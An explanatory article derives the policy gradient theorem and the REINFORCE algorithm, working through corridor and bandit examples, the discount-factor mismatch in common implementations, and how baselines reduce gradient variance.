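# The policy gradient theorem and REINFORCE: how reward-driven updates are estimated, and how far they are guaranteed to go

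## What problem do policy gradient methods solve?

Policy gradient methods are a family of algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The system takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and the algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists robot control, strategic games and reasoning in language models among the successes of the wider class of policy optimization methods. The classic policy gradient algorithm is REINFORCE, from 1992, and modern ones mostly refine it.

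A reward gives less information than the feedback in supervised learning, where each training example comes with its right answer. A reward measures only the action that the system took, so the system has to try other actions to find out whether they would have done better.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the system is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, where π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s. Policy gradient methods use policies that depend on a list of adjustable parameters θ, such as the weights of a neural network.

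Randomness lets the policy change smoothly with θ. A rule that always picked a single action would jump from one action to another as θ crossed some threshold, and a jump has no slope to follow. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) likewise note in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* that differentiation requires random policies when the set of actions is finite.

In a small example, a system starts in the first square of a three-square corridor, with an exit beyond the third. It can go left or right, and each step gives a reward of −1. Going left in the first square leaves it where it is, and in the middle square the controls are reversed, so "right" moves it left. The three squares look identical to the system, so its policy has only one number to adjust, the probability p of choosing "right".

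The return is the total reward of one run, so a run that takes seven steps to leave the corridor has a return of −7. The corridor needs no discounting, but when runs are long or endless, researchers usually discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives k steps later by γ^k, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.35. If no reward exceeds 1, the discounted return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

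Expected reward, J(θ), is the average return over all the chance involved: the policy's random choices, the environment's, and the draw of the starting state. It is the quantity that policy gradient methods try to maximise. In the corridor a little algebra gives it exactly:

J(p) = −(4 − 2p) / (p(1 − p))

J is −12 at p = 0.5 and peaks at about −11.7, when p ≈ 0.59. It falls without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. For example, a system that always chooses "right" moves back and forth between the first two squares forever. A policy that could tell the squares apart would choose right, left, right and score −3, the best possible in the corridor. This policy has only one parameter and cannot do better than about −11.7. The same gap can arise for any policy whose parameters are too few or too interdependent to express the ideal behaviour.

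### Value and advantage

J grades a whole policy. To improve one, it helps to grade single states and single actions, and three quantities do this:

- V(s), the value of a state, is the expected return from state s onward under the current policy.
- Q(s, a), the value of an action, is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on.
- A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage, is how much better action a is than the policy's average in that state.

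J is V averaged over the starting states. For the corridor at p = 0.5 the numbers come out whole:

| Square | V | Q(right) | Q(left) | A(right) | A(left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −12 | −11 | −13 | +1 | −1 |
| Middle | −10 | −13 | −7 | −3 | +3 |
| Third | −6 | −1 | −11 | +5 | −5 |

Within each square, the advantages weighted by the policy's probabilities always add up to zero, because an advantage is a difference from an average. Advantages also depend on the policy, so changing p changes every entry in the table.

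The table also shows why sharing parameters causes trouble. Choosing "right" more often would help in the first and third squares but hurt in the middle one, and the same p applies to all three. A tabular policy avoids this conflict because it has a separate parameter for every pair of state and action. It can also approximate an ideal policy as closely as one likes. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) restates the classical result that every finite problem with discounting has a deterministic policy that is best from every state at once.

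### The softmax policy and a bandit with three actions

Parameters can be any real numbers, while probabilities must be positive and add up to 1. The softmax function turns the former into the latter. Each action a in state s has a score θ(s, a), called a logit, and

π(a|s) = exp(θ(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(θ(s, b))

where the sum runs over all actions b. Only differences between logits matter, since adding 5 to all of them changes nothing. No action ever gets a probability of exactly zero. In a tabular softmax policy the logits are the parameters themselves, and in a neural network they are the network's outputs.

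A bandit, named after the slot machine, is the simplest problem on which to watch such a policy learn. It has one state, and each run ends after the system chooses one action and receives one reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) uses a bandit with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1.

Suppose the policy starts with logits of 0, 0.405 and 0.916. The exponentials are 1, 1.5 and 2.5, so the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Expected reward is

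J = 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.52

and the advantages are +0.48, +0.38 and −0.42. Now double the first exponential, from 1 to 2. The probabilities become 0.33, 0.25 and 0.42, and J rises to 0.60. Doubling the second exponential instead would raise J to about 0.61, slightly more, even though the second action is not the best one. The second action starts out more probable, so the same change to its logit shifts more probability.

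A language model fits this framework if the prompt is the state and the whole response is the action, as in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The reward can then arrive once, when the response is complete. *RAPID* (2025), which presents a training algorithm for small language models, therefore treats the task as a bandit problem in which the states are prompts.

### Gradient ascent

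The gradient of J, written ∇J(θ), is the list of J's slopes with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which J rises fastest. Gradient ascent moves the parameters a little way in that direction, over and over:

θ_new = θ + α ∇J(θ)

The positive number α is the step size, or learning rate.

A walker on a hillside in thick fog cannot see the summit but can feel which way the ground slopes. The walker takes a step uphill, feels the slope again, and repeats. Steps are long on steep ground and tiny on nearly level ground because their length is proportional to the slope.

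*Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods*, from a set of Harvard course notes, gives the standard warning that progress is slow if the step size α is too small and that the process can diverge if α is too large. On the hill J = −x², for example, the slope at x is −2x, so each step multiplies x by 1 − 2α. With α = 0.1, the distance to the summit shrinks by a fifth per step. With α = 1, x alternates forever between two points at the same height on opposite sides of the summit, and with α = 1.5, each step doubles the distance. For bandits with a softmax policy and rewards between 0 and 1, Mei and colleagues bound the curvature of J tightly enough to guarantee that a step size of 2/5 never lowers J, provided that the gradient is exact.

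That proviso is the hard part.

### Why J does not differentiate like a supervised loss

In supervised learning the thing to minimise is a loss, a measure of error on a fixed set of examples. The loss is an explicit formula in θ, and software can work backwards through the formula to get the gradient. Expected reward has a formula too:

J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ)

Here τ is one complete run, P_θ(τ) is its probability under the policy, and R(τ) is its return. θ affects only the probabilities. Suppose the system tries the third action of the bandit and gets a reward of 0.1. A small change in θ would have made that action slightly more or less likely, but the reward would still have been 0.1. The derivative of the observed reward with respect to θ is therefore zero, which gives no guidance on how to change θ. That guidance has to come from how often each run occurs, which can't be observed from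 a single run.

Computing the whole sum is possible in principle but usually impractical. With three actions and known rewards it takes one line of arithmetic, but with ten actions at each of twenty steps there are 10^20 possible sequences of actions. In most real problems, nobody knows the probabilities with which the environment moves from state to state either.

The reward may also be a black box. *CueRator* (2026) describes a system that analyses video by sound and picture. Its policy proposes numerical settings for a decision rule, and the reward is the accuracy of the rule's output on segments of the video. Because the rule contains thresholds, a small change in a setting usually leaves every output the same and occasionally flips one. The reward therefore changes in steps and has no useful gradient, which is why the system's designers trained the policy with REINFORCE. A human judge's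 verdict can't be differentiated either, because there is no formula for it.

In reinforcement learning the policy also produces its own data, so every update makes the earlier runs out of date, whereas a supervised data set stays the same while the parameters change. In the corridor, the average return is −12 at p = 0.5 and about −24 at p = 0.9, but the returns from the runs at p = 0.5 don't directly reveal that drop. Programmers often write a "loss" for policy gradients so that standard software can handle it, and its gradient is correct at the current parameters. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial on policy optimization, warns that after the first step on the same batch of data, this loss is no longer connected to performance and can be driven towards minus infinity while the policy gets worse.

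The policy gradient theorem makes the method workable by rewriting the slope of J as an average that the system can estimate from its own runs.

### Where the climb can end

Gradient ascent stops at a stationary point, which is a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero. A local optimum is a setting that no small change improves, and the global optimum is the best setting overall. On a smooth landscape without edges, every local optimum is a stationary point. A minimum is also stationary, but gradient ascent hardly ever ends at one unless it starts there.

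The remaining kind is the saddle, which rises in some directions and falls in others, like a mountain pass. The function x² − y² has one at the origin. A climber who starts exactly on the line x = 0 walks straight to the saddle and stops, with higher ground on both sides. A climber who starts slightly off that line eventually escapes. With a step size of 0.1 and a start at x = 0.001, x takes 38 steps to reach 1, and the climb looks stalled for much of that time.

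These distinctions matter because J is generally not concave. A concave function curves downward everywhere, like a dome, so every stationary point is a global optimum. Agarwal and colleagues show that J is generally non-concave both for softmax policies and for policies whose parameters are the probabilities themselves. Mei and colleagues show that for softmax policies, this non-concavity appears even in bandits.

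An objective that is not concave can still be free of bad local optima. Take a bandit with two actions and rewards of 1 and 0, and let x be the first action's logit minus the second's. Then J = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve. It is not concave, because its lower half curves upward, but it always increases with x, so it has no local optima. Without concavity, bad local optima are no longer ruled out in general, and whether they exist depends on the problem and the policy.

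The S-curve is also almost flat far to the left. At x = −5, its slope and J are both about 0.007, while the best possible value of J is 1. A policy can therefore be nearly stationary and still very bad, and Huang and colleagues find the same combination in their analysis of language-model training. On the right, the curve approaches 1 but never reaches it. A softmax policy can only approach certainty, so when the best policy always takes the same action, the softmax policy's logits have to grow without bound to approach it. Proving that gradient ascent "converges to the best policy" then means proving that J gets arbitrarily close to its best value, even though no finite θ reaches it.

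## How is the gradient of expected reward derived?

The main step of the derivation already appears in a single decision, so a bandit is the easiest place to start.

### One decision

In a bandit, expected reward is J(θ) = Σ_a π(a) r(a). The rewards do not contain θ, so

∇J = Σ_a ∇π(a) r(a)

This is correct, but the system can't estimate it directly by sampling. Sampling weights each action by its probability π(a), whereas the weights here are the slopes ∇π(a). The derivative of log x is 1/x, so the chain rule gives ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a), and therefore

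∇π(a) = π(a) ∇log π(a)

This is the log-derivative identity. Substituting it brings the missing probability back:

∇J = Σ_a π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a) = E[r(a) ∇log π(a)]

where E is the average over actions drawn from the policy. Each sampled action now supplies one term, its reward multiplied by ∇log π(a). The factor ∇log π(a) is the score function, and it points in the direction that makes the action more likely. The reward enters only as a number, so a human verdict works as well as a formula.

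For a softmax policy the score is simple. Taking action a pushes its own logit up by 1 − π(a) and pushes every other logit b down by π(b), with both pushes multiplied by the reward. In the earlier bandit, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and rewards 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, the pushes are:

| Action taken | Probability | Reward | Push on logit 1 | Push on logit 2 | Push on logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
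| First | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.80 | −0.30 | −0.50 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.18 | +0.63 | −0.45 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.02 | −0.03 | +0.05 |
| Average | | 0.52 | +0.096 | +0.114 | −0.210 |

The bottom row is the gradient. Taking the third action slightly raises its own logit, because its reward of 0.1 is positive. That logit falls on average only because taking the other two actions lowers it more, so an update from a single sample can move it in the wrong direction.

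Mei and colleagues give the bottom row in closed form:

∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) (r(a) − J) = π(a) A(a)

The slope is 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.096 for the first action and 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114 for the second. The second-best action gains fastest because its higher probability outweighs its smaller advantage. One update with a step size of 0.4 moves the probabilities to about 0.21, 0.32 and 0.47 and raises J from 0.52 to about 0.546. Because of the factor π(a), a rare action gains slowly however good it is. At a probability of 0.001, an advantage of 0.48 gives a slope of less than 0.0005.

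A useful by-product comes from setting every reward to 1. J is then always 1 and its gradient is zero, so

E[∇log π(a)] = 0

The score averages to zero under the policy's own choices. OpenAI's tutorial names this the Expected Grad-Log-Prob lemma, for want of a standard name.

### A whole run

The log-derivative identity holds for any probability that depends on θ, including the probability of a complete run τ. That gives ∇J = E[R(τ) ∇log P_θ(τ)]. At first sight this is no help, because P_θ(τ) contains the environment's unknown probabilities:

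P_θ(τ) = P(s_0) π(a_0|s_0) P(s_1|s_0, a_0) π(a_1|s_1) …

The logarithm turns this product into a sum:

log P_θ(τ) = log P(s_0) + Σ_t log π(a_t|s_t) + Σ_t log P(s_{t+1}|s_t, a_t)

θ appears only in the policy terms. The environment terms have a gradient of zero and drop out, which leaves

∇J = E[R(τ) Σ_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t)]

The system can compute this without a model of the environment because it has access to its own action probabilities. The environment matters only because it affects which runs occur and what they return.

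This formula multiplies the score of every action by the whole return, including rewards that arrived before the action. If the system wanders through the corridor for ten steps and then makes a good move, those ten steps count against the move. The earlier rewards can be left out without changing the gradient, because by the time the system reaches state s_t they are fixed and the score of the next action averages to zero, so the product of the two also averages to zero. Leaving them out removes some of the noise from the gradient estimate.

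The argument fails for rewards that come after the action, because a later reward can carry information about the action, and the score then need not average to zero. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a companion page to the tutorial, illustrates this with a person who chooses each morning between jogging and going to work early, with equal odds. Knowing what happened before the choice leaves the odds at 50–50, but knowing that the person went to work early makes the choice certain.

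With discounting, the rewards from step t onward contribute γ^t r_t + γ^(t+1) r_{t+1} + …, which equals γ^t G_t if G_t is the return counted afresh from step t. So

∇J = E[Σ_t γ^t G_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t)]

The average of G_t, given the state and action, is Q(s_t, a_t). Replacing G_t with Q and adding up all visits to each state gives the policy gradient theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (1999), stated the theorem as

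∇J = Σ_s d(s) Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a), where d(s) = Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s)

The weight d(s) is the expected number of visits to state s, with later visits discounted. The policy can be any differentiable function of θ, and γ may equal 1 if every run ends. Agarwal and colleagues rescale d(s) to sum to 1 over all states, which multiplies the formula by 1/(1 − γ).

Sutton and colleagues' proof works with values instead of whole runs. The value of a state is V(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Q(s, a), and the product rule gives

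∇V(s) = Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a) + Σ_a π(a|s) ∇Q(s, a)

The value of an action is Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) V(s'). Here θ affects only V(s'), the value of the next state, so ∇Q(s, a) = γ Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) ∇V(s'). Writing g(s) for Σ_a ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a), the equation becomes

∇V(s) = g(s) + γ E[∇V(s')]

V itself obeys the same recursion, with the expected reward in the place of g. So just as V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards along a run, ∇V(s) is the expected discounted sum of g. Substituting the equation into itself shows this explicitly:

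∇V(s_0) = g(s_0) + γ E[g(s_1)] + γ² E[g(s_2)] + …

After n substitutions the remainder is γ^n E[∇V(s_n)], which shrinks to zero as n grows when γ is below 1. Grouping the terms by state gives the theorem.

The theorem also covers tasks that never end, where J is the average reward per step. In this case, d(s) is the long-run share of time spent in state s, and values count reward relative to the average. The recursion becomes ∇J = g(s) + E[∇V(s')] − ∇V(s). Averaging over d(s) cancels the two ∇V terms, because the next state then has the same distribution as the current one.

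Sutton and colleagues credit Marbach and Tsitsiklis (1998) with first discussing this form of the gradient for average reward, building on a related expression by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan (1995) and by Cao and Chen (1997). Sutton and colleagues added the case with a starting state and a simpler, more direct proof. They note that Williams's theory of REINFORCE (1988, 1992) can also be read as implying the formula, and that Konda and Tsitsiklis had independently reached a very similar result. They also point to work by Baxter and Bartlett.

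The corridor offers a check. Raising p moves the same amount of probability from "left" to "right" in every square, so g(s) is just Q(right) − Q(left). At p = 0.5 the numbers are:

| Square | Expected visits | Q(right) − Q(left) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | +2 | +12 |
| Middle | 4 | −6 | −24 |
| Third | 2 | +10 | +20 |

The products add up to 8. Differentiating the corridor's exact formula for J at p = 0.5 also gives 8.

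### Why the state distribution needs no derivative

Changing the policy changes which states the system visits, yet the theorem contains no derivative of d(s). This looks especially odd in the corridor, where every step gives a reward of −1 in either direction. J is therefore minus the expected number of visits, and p can affect J only by changing the visits. At p = 0.5, raising p reduces the visits to the first and third squares at a rate of 4 each and leaves the middle square's visits unchanged, which accounts for the whole slope of 8.

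The derivative of d(s) does appear if J is written in terms of immediate rewards, as Σ_s d(s) Σ_a π(a|s) r(s, a), because the product rule then produces a term with ∇d(s). Computing that term would require knowing how the environment responds to a change in behaviour. The theorem has Q(s, a) in place of r(s, a), and Q already includes the rewards in all the states to which an action leads. In the corridor, going right from the third square is worth 10 more than going left because it saves ten future steps on average.

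Sutton and colleagues point out that the gradient is convenient to estimate by sampling because it contains no ∇d(s) term. A system that follows its policy visits states in their natural proportions, so it only has to discount later visits. However, Q is usually unknown. The system can use the observed return in its place, as REINFORCE does, or learn an approximation.

Replacing Q with a learned approximation normally introduces error into the gradient, but Sutton and colleagues found a case in which it doesn't. The approximation must be a linear combination of the components of the score function and the best least-squares fit to Q under the policy's own behaviour. The remaining error is then uncorrelated with the score, so it cancels out of the gradient. Because the score averages to zero over the policy's actions in each state, the approximation does too, which makes it an estimate of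 the advantage more than of Q.

In the exact formula, Q(s, a) can also be replaced by the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s). The action probabilities in each state always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and subtracting V(s) from every Q(s, a) leaves the policy gradient unchanged. Agarwal and colleagues note that the advantage form fails when the parameters are the probabilities themselves and the formula treats them as free to vary separately, because their sum is then no longer held at 1.

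The theorem gives a slope, so it describes only infinitely small changes. For a change of any size, Agarwal and colleagues use the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford proved in 2002:

J(new) − J(old) = Σ_s d_new(s) Σ_a π_new(a|s) A_old(s, a)

The visits in this sum are those of the new policy. Moving the corridor's p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises J by about 0.33, but with the old policy's visits the sum comes to 0.8, more than twice the true gain. A step one tenth as long makes the error about a hundred times smaller. The shift in visits therefore doesn't change the slope, but it has a large effect on a long step. This is one reason to take short steps and collect fresh runs between them.

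### The discount factor that most code leaves out

The exact gradient for a discounted objective contains discounting in two places. Inside Q, it reduces the value of rewards that arrive long after an action. In the weight γ^t, it reduces the influence of actions that the system takes late in a run. Common code keeps the discounting inside Q and drops γ^t:

Exact gradient: E[Σ_t γ^t Q(s_t, a_t) ∇log π(a_t|s_t)]

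Common update: E[Σ_t Q(s_t, a_t) ∇log π(a_t|s_t)]

At γ = 0.99, the exact formula gives an action at step 500 less than 1% of the weight of an action at the start, while the common update weights them equally. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, say the common update omits this discounting because many programs store the steps of recent runs in a buffer and sample from it uniformly. Thomas (2014), in *Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms*, had shown that several popular algorithms had this kind of bias although their designers had described them as unbiased.

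That left open whether the common update might be the gradient of some other sensible objective. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, proved that it need not be the gradient of any function at all. Their counterexample has two states. In state 1, action a₁ leads to state 2, while a₂ ends the run. In state 2, a₁ earns a reward of 1 and a₂ earns nothing, and the run ends either way. Each state has its own parameter, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the probabilities of choosing a₁ in the two states. Writing σ₁′ and σ₂′ for their slopes, the two directions are:

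Exact gradient: (γσ₁′σ₂, γσ₁σ₂′)

Common update: (γσ₁′σ₂, σ₁σ₂′)

If an update is the gradient of a smooth function, its θ₁ component changes with θ₂ at the same rate as its θ₂ component changes with θ₁. For the common update, these rates are γσ₁′σ₂′ and σ₁′σ₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1, so it is not the gradient of any smooth function.

That isn't necessarily harmful. Both components in this example are positive, so the common update still raises J. Nota and Thomas point out that an update can improve an objective without being its gradient, so they looked for a case where the common update fails. They found one where the system ends up with the worst possible policy.

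In that case, γ is 0 and one parameter sets the probability of a₁ in every state. Every run passes through state 1, where a₁ earns +1 and a₂ earns −1, and then through state 2, where a₁ earns −2 and leads to a reward of +100, while a₂ earns +2 and leads to −100. Always choosing a₁ is best whether or not later rewards count. The exact gradient at γ = 0 gives state 2 no weight, so it raises the probability of a₁. The common update gives state 2 full weight but counts only the immediate rewards there, which favor a₂ by 4. This outweighs a₁'s advantage of 2 in state 1, so the policy approaches always choosing a₂, with a total reward of −99 instead of +99.

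The example is extreme, and in this task any γ above 0.01 would reverse the outcome. Nota and Thomas argue that similar failures can occur at 0.99 or higher when runs are long enough. The failure also depends on states sharing a parameter, which is normal in a neural network.

They also reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular software library. All eight left out the explicit γ^t weighting. Only one of the accompanying papers mentioned it, and two made false claims about the gradient. However, the theorem doesn't cover every feature of these algorithms. PPO, for instance, repeatedly improves a substitute objective on a fixed batch of data, and that objective does have a gradient.

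### How much the omission matters

Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, compares the common update with the gradient of undiscounted reward, which is often what practitioners care about. He rewrites total undiscounted reward as

J = Σ_s w(s) V_γ(s)

where V_γ is the discounted value and w(s) is the probability of starting in s plus (1 − γ) times the expected number of later visits. Differentiating this product gives one sum with ∇V_γ and another with ∇w. The common update is exactly the sum with ∇V_γ. What it lacks is the effect of the policy on the state weights, the kind of term that full Q-values would have absorbed. In the example with the worst policy, the missing term contains the fact that the choice in state 2 decides whether the run reaches +100 or −100.

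The missing term is at most proportional to 1 − γ, so it shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1. Nota shows that the standard convergence guarantee for undiscounted reward holds again if γ rises towards 1 fast enough relative to the decreasing step size.

Wang and colleagues instead keep γ fixed and compare the common update with the discounted gradient. For tabular policies, they prove that the common update still reaches the best possible J if the updates have no sampling noise and every state has some chance of being the starting state. It can get there faster or slower than the exact gradient, depending on the problem. For general policies they have no such guarantee, but they show that the two directions, after rescaling, differ by at most an amount proportional to 1 − γ. In their tests with neural networks, the two methods generally behaved more alike as γ rose, and at lower values the common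 update sometimes learned faster.

Restoring γ^t is a simple correction, but it can make learning worse. In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2020), Zhang, Laroche and colleagues suggest that late steps help a neural network learn useful internal features, and that the exact weighting largely discards this benefit. They tested the idea on simulated robots by letting the extra weight on late steps influence only the features. The exact weighting did better on tasks they built so that the reward changes sign partway through a run, which means that what is learned from late steps is wrong for early ones. *Correcting discount-factor mismatch in on-policy policy gradient methods* (2023) proposes a compromise that keeps the ordinary sampling of states and multiplies each update by an estimated correction.

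The mismatch is therefore a mathematical error, but usually a modest one in practice when γ is close to 1. It disappears when each run has only one step, and also when γ = 1, since γ^t is then always 1. Recent work on training language models uses γ = 1, according to *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025).

The proof above relied on γ^n shrinking to zero, so it does not work when γ is 1 and runs have no fixed limit. Lee and Ryu show that J can jump in this case. Suppose that staying in a state gives a reward of 0 and leaving it gives a reward of −1. A policy that always stays has a value of 0, but any chance of leaving, however small, means that the policy eventually leaves and has a value of −1. J therefore jumps between 0 and −1 and has no slope at the jump.

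Softmax policies avoid the problem because they give every action a positive probability. The set of states that the system eventually leaves for good is the same under all such policies. Lee and Ryu assume that total rewards are finite under every policy, which holds when a language model receives a single reward at the end of its response. States that the system keeps returning to forever must then have an average reward of zero, so they contribute nothing to J. If d(s) counts visits only to the states that the system eventually leaves, it is finite, and the policy gradient theorem holds in its original form.

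## How does REINFORCE estimate the gradient, and how noisy is the estimate?

REINFORCE estimates the average in the policy gradient theorem from a few runs, or just one. The estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far off and can even point in a direction that lowers expected reward.

Another way to estimate the gradient is to change each parameter slightly and measure how the reward changes. For a network with a million parameters, one gradient would then take at least a million extra simulations. Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, trace the idea of getting the whole gradient from a single simulation to work in the late 1960s by Aleksandrov, Sysoyev and Shemeneva and by Rubinstein. Williams developed it independently for neural networks.

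### Williams's algorithm

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, studied networks whose units choose their outputs at random. After each trial, every weight w changes by

Δw = α (r − b) ∂log π/∂w

where α is the learning rate, r is the reward and b is a baseline, a number that the system picks without looking at the action. The name REINFORCE is an acronym for this formula: "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The nonnegative factor is α, the offset reinforcement is r − b, and the characteristic eligibility is the weight's component of the score.

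Williams's Theorem 1 states that the average update never points downhill on J. Each weight's average change equals its learning rate times the slope of J with respect to that weight. The inner product of the average update and the gradient is therefore the sum, over all weights, of the learning rate times the squared slope, which cannot be negative. If every learning rate is positive, this inner product is zero only where the gradient is zero. If all the learning rates equal α, the update is an unbiased estimate of the gradient step α∇J.

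Theorem 2 gives the same guarantee for episodes of several steps with one reward at the end. To prove it, Williams treated a network that runs for k steps as k copies of the network, one after another, with the same weights. The slopes of the copies add up, and so do their scores. The algorithm for whole runs is then:

1. Choose starting parameters θ, a learning rate α and a baseline b.
2. Run the policy from start to finish. After each action, add its score ∇log π(a_t|s_t) to a running total.
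3. At the end of the run, compute the return R.
4. Add α (R − b) times the running total to θ.
5. Adjust b if desired, for example by moving it towards R, and start a new run from step 2.

The running total takes one number per parameter, so the system doesn't have to store the run.

### Why a baseline leaves the average update unchanged

In a bandit, the average of the update direction with a baseline is

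E[(r(a) − b) ∇log π(a)] = E[r(a) ∇log π(a)] − b E[∇log π(a)] = ∇J − b × 0 = ∇J

because the score averages to zero. The baseline can be any number, and it can differ from state to state, since the score averages to zero within each state. It must not depend on the action, because b could then not come out of the average. If b were always equal to r(a), for instance, every update would be zero.

A common baseline, which Williams takes from Sutton's 1984 thesis, is a running average of past rewards that excludes the current one. Some methods for language models use the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. The baseline can also use information that is not given to the policy, which causes no bias as long as that information is independent of the action given the state. For example, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) use reference solutions to help compute baselines in *To Critic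 Or Not To Critic*.

### The three-action bandit with and without a baseline

In the earlier bandit, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and the expected reward is 0.52. The table lists the possible one-sample updates to the three logits, before multiplication by the learning rate.

| Action taken | Probability | No baseline | Baseline 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
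| First | 0.2 | (+0.80, −0.30, −0.50) | (+0.384, −0.144, −0.240) |
| Second | 0.3 | (−0.18, +0.63, −0.45) | (−0.076, +0.266, −0.190) |
| Third | 0.5 | (−0.02, −0.03, +0.05) | (+0.084, +0.126, −0.210) |
| Average | | (+0.096, +0.114, −0.210) | (+0.096, +0.114, −0.210) |

The updates in both columns average to the gradient, but those with the baseline lie much closer to it. The total variance, which is the average squared distance between a single update and the gradient, is about 0.32 without the baseline and 0.046 with it. Without the baseline, the system would have to average about seven samples to get the same variance.

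The third row shows the clearest difference. With a learning rate of 0.4 and no baseline, sampling the worst action raises its probability from 0.500 to 0.508. With the baseline, the same sample lowers it to 0.468. Since half of all samples are of this action, half of all updates without a baseline point towards lower expected reward, while all three updates with the baseline point towards higher expected reward. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) use the term "committal" behaviour for the tendency to repeat whatever the system has just done. This tendency can affect which action the policy ends up with.

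Without a baseline, the noise also changes when a constant is added to every reward. Adding 10 leaves the gradient unchanged, since all actions gain equally, but raises the variance from 0.32 to about 71. With a baseline equal to the expected reward, the variance stays at 0.046 because the baseline rises by 10 too.

### The baseline with the least noise

The average update doesn't depend on b, so minimising the variance means minimising the average squared length of the update. Let |s|² be the squared length of the score. Then

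E[(r − b)² |s|²] = E[r² |s|²] − 2b E[r |s|²] + b² E[|s|²]

This is a quadratic in b, and setting its derivative to zero gives

b* = E[r |s|²] / E[|s|²]

The best baseline, b*, is therefore an average of the rewards that gives more weight to actions with longer score vectors. In the bandit, the squared lengths are 0.98, 0.78 and 0.38, so the two good actions get extra weight. This makes b* about 0.69, which is above the expected reward of 0.52. Using b* as the baseline instead of the expected reward reduces the variance from 0.046 to 0.029.

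Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, treat baselines as control variates, a standard tool for reducing noise in simulations. Greensmith and colleagues show that the variance with any baseline is the minimum plus a weighted squared distance from the best baseline. For the bandit this gives

variance ≈ 0.029 + 0.62 (b − 0.69)²

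A baseline can therefore also do harm. Here, any value above about 1.37 is worse than no baseline at all.

With only two actions, the best baseline removes the noise completely. If the rewards are 1 and 0 and the good action has probability p, then b* = 1 − p. Whichever action is sampled, the update then raises the good action's logit, measured relative to the other one, by p(1 − p).

Most algorithms nevertheless use the expected reward, or in longer tasks the value V(s), as the baseline. They do so because the minimum-variance baseline b* depends on the score's length, which typically takes a lot of computation (*Shrinking the Variance*, 2025). *KL for a KL* (2026), which applies baselines to training one language model to imitate another, also derives b* but then uses the value function. The loss from using a simpler baseline can be small. Williams reports that in Dayan's 1990 simulations,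 learning was only slightly faster with the minimum-variance baseline than with the mean reward.

Early in training, the good actions are often rare and have long scores, so b* exceeds the expected reward. Once the policy favours the best action, that action's score becomes short and b* falls below the expected reward. At probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, for example, b* is 0.73 while the expected reward is 0.94.

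### Longer runs

In a run of T steps, REINFORCE multiplies the return by the sum of T scores, one from each step. Each score averages to zero whatever happened before it, so scores from different steps are uncorrelated. The average squared length of their sum is therefore the sum of their average squared lengths, which grows in proportion to T.

If the total reward always lies between 0 and 1, the variance is at most proportional to T. If every step can add a reward of up to R, the total reward can be as large as TR. Its square contributes a factor of T², so the bound grows as T³. The actual variance can be smaller than these bounds.

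Wei and colleagues measured how the noise grows with run length on two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah, with a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of each run. They measured noise by the noise scale ν, which is the variance of the gradient estimate from one run divided by the squared length of the gradient. Their estimator used the average reward of a group of runs as its baseline. Making the runs 40 times as long, from 5 steps to 200, raised ν about 41 times for the pendulum, from 13 to 533, and 28 times for the robot, from 144 to 4,032.

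For an unbiased estimate averaged over B runs, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is about

1 / √(1 + ν/B)

At ν = 4,032, the estimate from a batch of 64 runs has a cosine of about 0.125 with the gradient. That is an angle of about 83 degrees, which is almost perpendicular. With 4,032 runs, the angle is 45 degrees. Such noisy estimates can still be useful because errors from successive updates partly cancel, while the steps along the gradient add up.

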